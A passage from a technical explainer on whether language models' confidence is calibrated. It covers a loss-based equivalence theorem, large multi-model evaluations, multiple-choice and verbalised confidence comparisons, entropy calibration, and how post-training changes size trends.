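$$c'=\frac{c\,e^{\tau(c)}}{c\,e^{\tau(c)}+1-c}$$

A factor of 0.64, for instance, turns a confidence of 0.7 into 0.6. Their equivalence theorem states that a model's confidence in its favoured answers is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss on them. The theorem holds for models of any size and for every way of grouping replies.

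The theorem alone does not show that real models are calibrated. The argument needs two more steps, which Nakkiran and colleagues have only partly proved.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Confidence is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers the loss | Proved |
| Pretraining already makes any loss-lowering adjustment that the model could easily learn | Assumed; earlier work proved a similar but weaker result |
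| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict which answer it will give | Proved only that a small added circuit could compute them, not that training would find it |

A model needs the third step because it writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it must change the probability of its first word, which might be "It's" or "The". It can do this correctly only if it can estimate how likely each first word is to lead to "Paris".

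The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore do not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

A more general version of the theorem covers models that are only nearly calibrated. For the log loss, it implies that a model with an expected calibration error (ECE) of ε could lower its loss by at least 2ε² nats per answer. This minimum is 0.08 nats for an ECE of 0.20 but only 0.0018 nats for an ECE of 0.03. Training therefore creates much more pressure to remove large calibration errors than small ones.

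### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on base and post-trained models with 0.5B to 72B parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for the mathematics questions, after written reasoning. The combinations of models, question sets and answer styles gave more than 650 evaluations, each using up to 10,000 questions and 50 sampled replies per question. The researchers measured calibration with a version of ECE that averages smoothly over neighbouring confidences instead of using bins.

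Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning. This held for the smallest models and for both styles of answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often do not publish how much data and computation they used. For base models answering without reasoning, they found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. This comparison does not separate size from accuracy, so it does not show whether a 70B model would be better calibrated than a 7B model that answered equally many questions correctly.

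The base models' calibration errors were all small, so the more accurate models must also have been more confident. If confidence had been similar across models, their calibration errors would have differed by nearly as much as their accuracies. In Shen's small post-trained models, by contrast, verbalised confidence hardly changed while accuracy rose.

Sampled confidence makes it easier for a weak model to be well calibrated on hard questions. A model that gives 50 different wrong answers to a SimpleQA question has a confidence of 0.02 and an accuracy of zero, so it is almost perfectly calibrated on that question even if it can't identify any question it can answer.

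Another bias tends to make weaker models look slightly worse calibrated. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more frequent one will make up about 56% of 50 replies on average, but if the model is calibrated, each answer is right only half the time. A model that nearly always gives the same answer doesn't have this error. Despite this bias in favor of more capable models, no trend appeared.

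Size did matter when models answered in full sentences. The researchers trained a small set of added parameters on Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5B to 14B to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, which final answers each model would give. Calibration was poor where this prediction was difficult, which was when the models reasoned in writing and, for the 0.5B model, also when it answered in full sentences. A model can therefore be too small to predict its own answer when the phrasing varies, and the argument then gives no reason to expect it to be calibrated.

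When they wrote out their reasoning, base models were underconfident on the mathematics questions. Suppose 30 of 50 replies reach the correct answer and the other 20 go wrong in various ways. The most frequent answer is right, but its confidence is only 30/50, or 0.6. If this happens on most questions, accuracy can be close to 100% while confidence is much lower.

For the configurations that were mostly overconfident, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relationship between accuracy (*a*) and calibration error, except that the error cannot exceed 1 − *a*. For the underconfident ones, error tended to fall only as accuracy approached 100%, and the researchers are not sure this pattern is robust.

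### Multiple-choice studies that did find gains

These results seem to conflict with the multiple-choice studies. Kadavath and colleagues found lower ECE in larger base models on BIG-bench, and Zhu and colleagues found the same for Pythia on MMLU. Nakkiran and colleagues also cite Plaut and colleagues for this trend, but Plaut and colleagues studied post-trained models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes another analysis, in which larger models generally gave more accurate confidence estimates on sentiment and sentence-inference tasks. Higher accuracy could explain some of that improvement too.

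Multiple-choice questions are a special case of the loss argument in which each answer letter is its own group. The argument therefore predicts that models of every size will be well calibrated on these questions too, so the poorer calibration of small models needs an explanation.

One possible explanation is the answer format. Lettered questions are probably rare in ordinary text, so calibrating the letters may barely reduce the training loss. Suppose one training token in a million is an answer letter, and a model has an ECE of 0.20 on those letters. Correcting this would lower the loss by at least 0.08 nats per letter, but that averages to only 0.00000008 nats per token of training text. A larger model might learn this rarely needed correction where a smaller one does not. The explanation would also fit Zhu and colleagues' 1.4B Pythia model, whose ECE on MMLU kept falling for most of its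 training while accuracy barely rose. Testing it would require asking base models of several sizes the same questions with and without lettered options.

Chance-level effects are a better-supported explanation for Pythia. Its models all scored close to 25% on MMLU, so they could lower their ECE by spreading probability more evenly over the four answer letters. On open questions, a weak model can instead reach a low ECE by giving all its answers very low confidence. Small models are therefore more likely to look badly calibrated on multiple-choice tests. The same effect could explain part of the BIG-bench trend if the smaller models were near chance on many of the tasks.

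The result also depends on the type of confidence measured. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence in three ways for the same base models on MMLU. Each cell gives the smaller model's ECE, followed by the larger model's.

| Base models | Option probability | P(True) | Verbalised percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.066, 0.057 | 0.191, 0.027 | 0.348, 0.173 |
| Qwen3 4B and 30B | 0.043, 0.040 | 0.164, 0.133 | 0.454, 0.404 |
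| Gemma 3 4B and 27B | 0.062, 0.103 | 0.021, 0.043 | 0.456, 0.521 |

For P(True) and the verbalised percentage, every model rated all four options of every question, so a quarter of the rated answers are right whatever the model's size, as in a candidate-aligned comparison. The large gain in P(True) from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B therefore cannot come from a higher share of right answers, although the 70B model probably recognises more of them. The Brier score for P(True) also fell from 0.193, slightly worse than the guessing baseline of 0.1875, to 0.099.

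Gemma 3 4B had the lowest ECE for P(True) in the table, but its Brier score was 0.188, almost identical to the baseline. Its ratings were calibrated because they contained almost no information. The 27B model's ECE was higher, but its Brier score of 0.180 was slightly better.

The differences in ECE for option probability are too small to interpret. Most of the accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few answers in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of around 0.05. Across these three pairs, size has no clear effect on calibration for option probability, calibration for P(True) improves greatly in one family, and ECE for verbalised confidence is high at both sizes in every family. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not cover verbalised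 confidence.

### Entropy calibration

Another way to avoid the effect of accuracy is to use a measure that does not count right answers. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared how uncertain a model is when it writes with how badly it predicts human writing. Its uncertainty is its entropy, the average of −log *p* over tokens that it generates itself. Its prediction error is its log loss, the average of −log *p* over tokens that people wrote. A model is entropy-calibrated if the two are equal:

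$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model's text}}[-\log p]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[-\log p]$$

If entropy is too high, the text tends to become incoherent, and if it is too low, the text tends to become repetitive.

Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from four families, with roughly 0.5B to 70B parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Their entropy started close to their log loss on human text but rose as they generated more, while the log loss stayed level or fell slightly. A model trains only on human-written text, but when it generates, each small error becomes part of the text it continues from, so errors accumulate.

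The researchers measured the effect of size by fitting a power law in which calibration error is proportional to *N*^*b*, where *N* is the number of parameters. If *b* is zero, size has no effect on calibration error.

| | Wikipedia and stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0.0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

A tenfold increase in size would therefore leave the older families' error on ordinary text unchanged and reduce the newer families' error by about 26%. On code, it would reduce error by about 37% for the older families and 55% for the newer ones.

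Higher capability alone would not produce this improvement. Larger models predict human text better, so their log loss is lower. Since entropy was already above the log loss, the calibration error would have grown if entropy had stayed the same. The larger models' entropy must therefore have fallen about as much as their log loss on ordinary text, and by more on code.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference between text and code with a simplified model of rare words. Suppose the *i*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, and a generated text goes wrong whenever it includes a token that appeared only once in training. With *m* training tokens, the chance of this at each step is proportional to

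$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

The measured α was 0.92 for Wikipedia, 1.11 for stories and 1.5 for code. If training data grow in proportion to model size, the predicted exponents are 0.09, −0.10 and −0.33, fairly close to the fitted ones. The reason is that ordinary text has so many rare words that more data keep adding new ones. However, three datasets are few for testing this relationship. The newer model families may have improved because of changes in their training data, which their developers have not published.

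Entropy calibration can fail even when next-token predictions on human text are well calibrated, because it is measured on the model's own output. The loss argument suggests why this failure might persist in large models. In theory, raising the probability of every complete text to the same power and rescaling would calibrate entropy without increasing the log loss. But to make this adjustment, a model that writes one token at a time would have to predict how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each possible next token. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure using these predictions would work, but it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. Pretraining can't be expected to have already made an adjustment this hard to compute.

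### How post-training creates a size trend

Post-training changes the objective, so the loss argument no longer applies. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison, post-training raised accuracy in every model but also raised the ECE of option probabilities. The increase in ECE was smaller for the larger model in each family (0.05 compared with 0.10 for Llama 3.1, 0.10 compared with 0.20 for Qwen3, and 0.14 compared with 0.36 for Gemma 3).

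As a result, size has a different effect before and after post-training. The table shows the change from the smaller to the larger model. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, and the results for post-trained models use the chat template.

| Family | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Post-trained: accuracy | Post-trained: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | +11.2 | −0.009 | +10.2 | −0.058 |
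| Qwen3 | +13.7 | −0.003 | +10.2 | −0.104 |
| Gemma 3 | +23.5 | +0.041 | +16.4 | −0.176 |

For post-trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3, ECE fell by almost as much as accuracy rose. If the models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence was about 0.97 at both sizes of Qwen3 and 0.99 or higher at both sizes of Gemma 3. The larger models were better calibrated because they were more accurate, not because they were less confident. By the same estimate, mean confidence in Llama 3.1 rose by about 4 points, so its gain in accuracy more than accounts for its drop in ECE.

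This estimate assumes that ECE was calculated only on the chosen answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but their figures fit scoring only the chosen answer better. They report an ECE of 0.42 for post-trained Gemma 3 4B. If the model put all its probability on one letter, scoring only the chosen answer would give 0.42, while scoring all four would give 0.21.

The Brier score would not show the difference between base and post-trained models. Among the base models, the Brier score improved with size in every family, including Gemma 3, where ECE rose.

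The type of post-training matters too. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B with the same number of parameters: the base model, one trained further to predict example replies, and one that was then also trained to prefer some replies over others. The first two were trained with the kind of loss that the argument requires, and both were better calibrated than the third, which was clearly miscalibrated.

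Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the models identical answers, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. P(True) was 0.16 higher on average, and ECE 0.10 higher, when the answer appeared as the model's reply. The increase in ECE was half as large in the larger Gemma 3 model as in the smaller one, but it grew with size in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

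On Cao and colleagues' measure, instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss, leaving the largest tuned models with entropy below their log loss. Both changes were greater in larger Qwen2.5 models, but not consistently so in other families. A base model can therefore be too uncertain when generating text, while its post-trained version is too certain.
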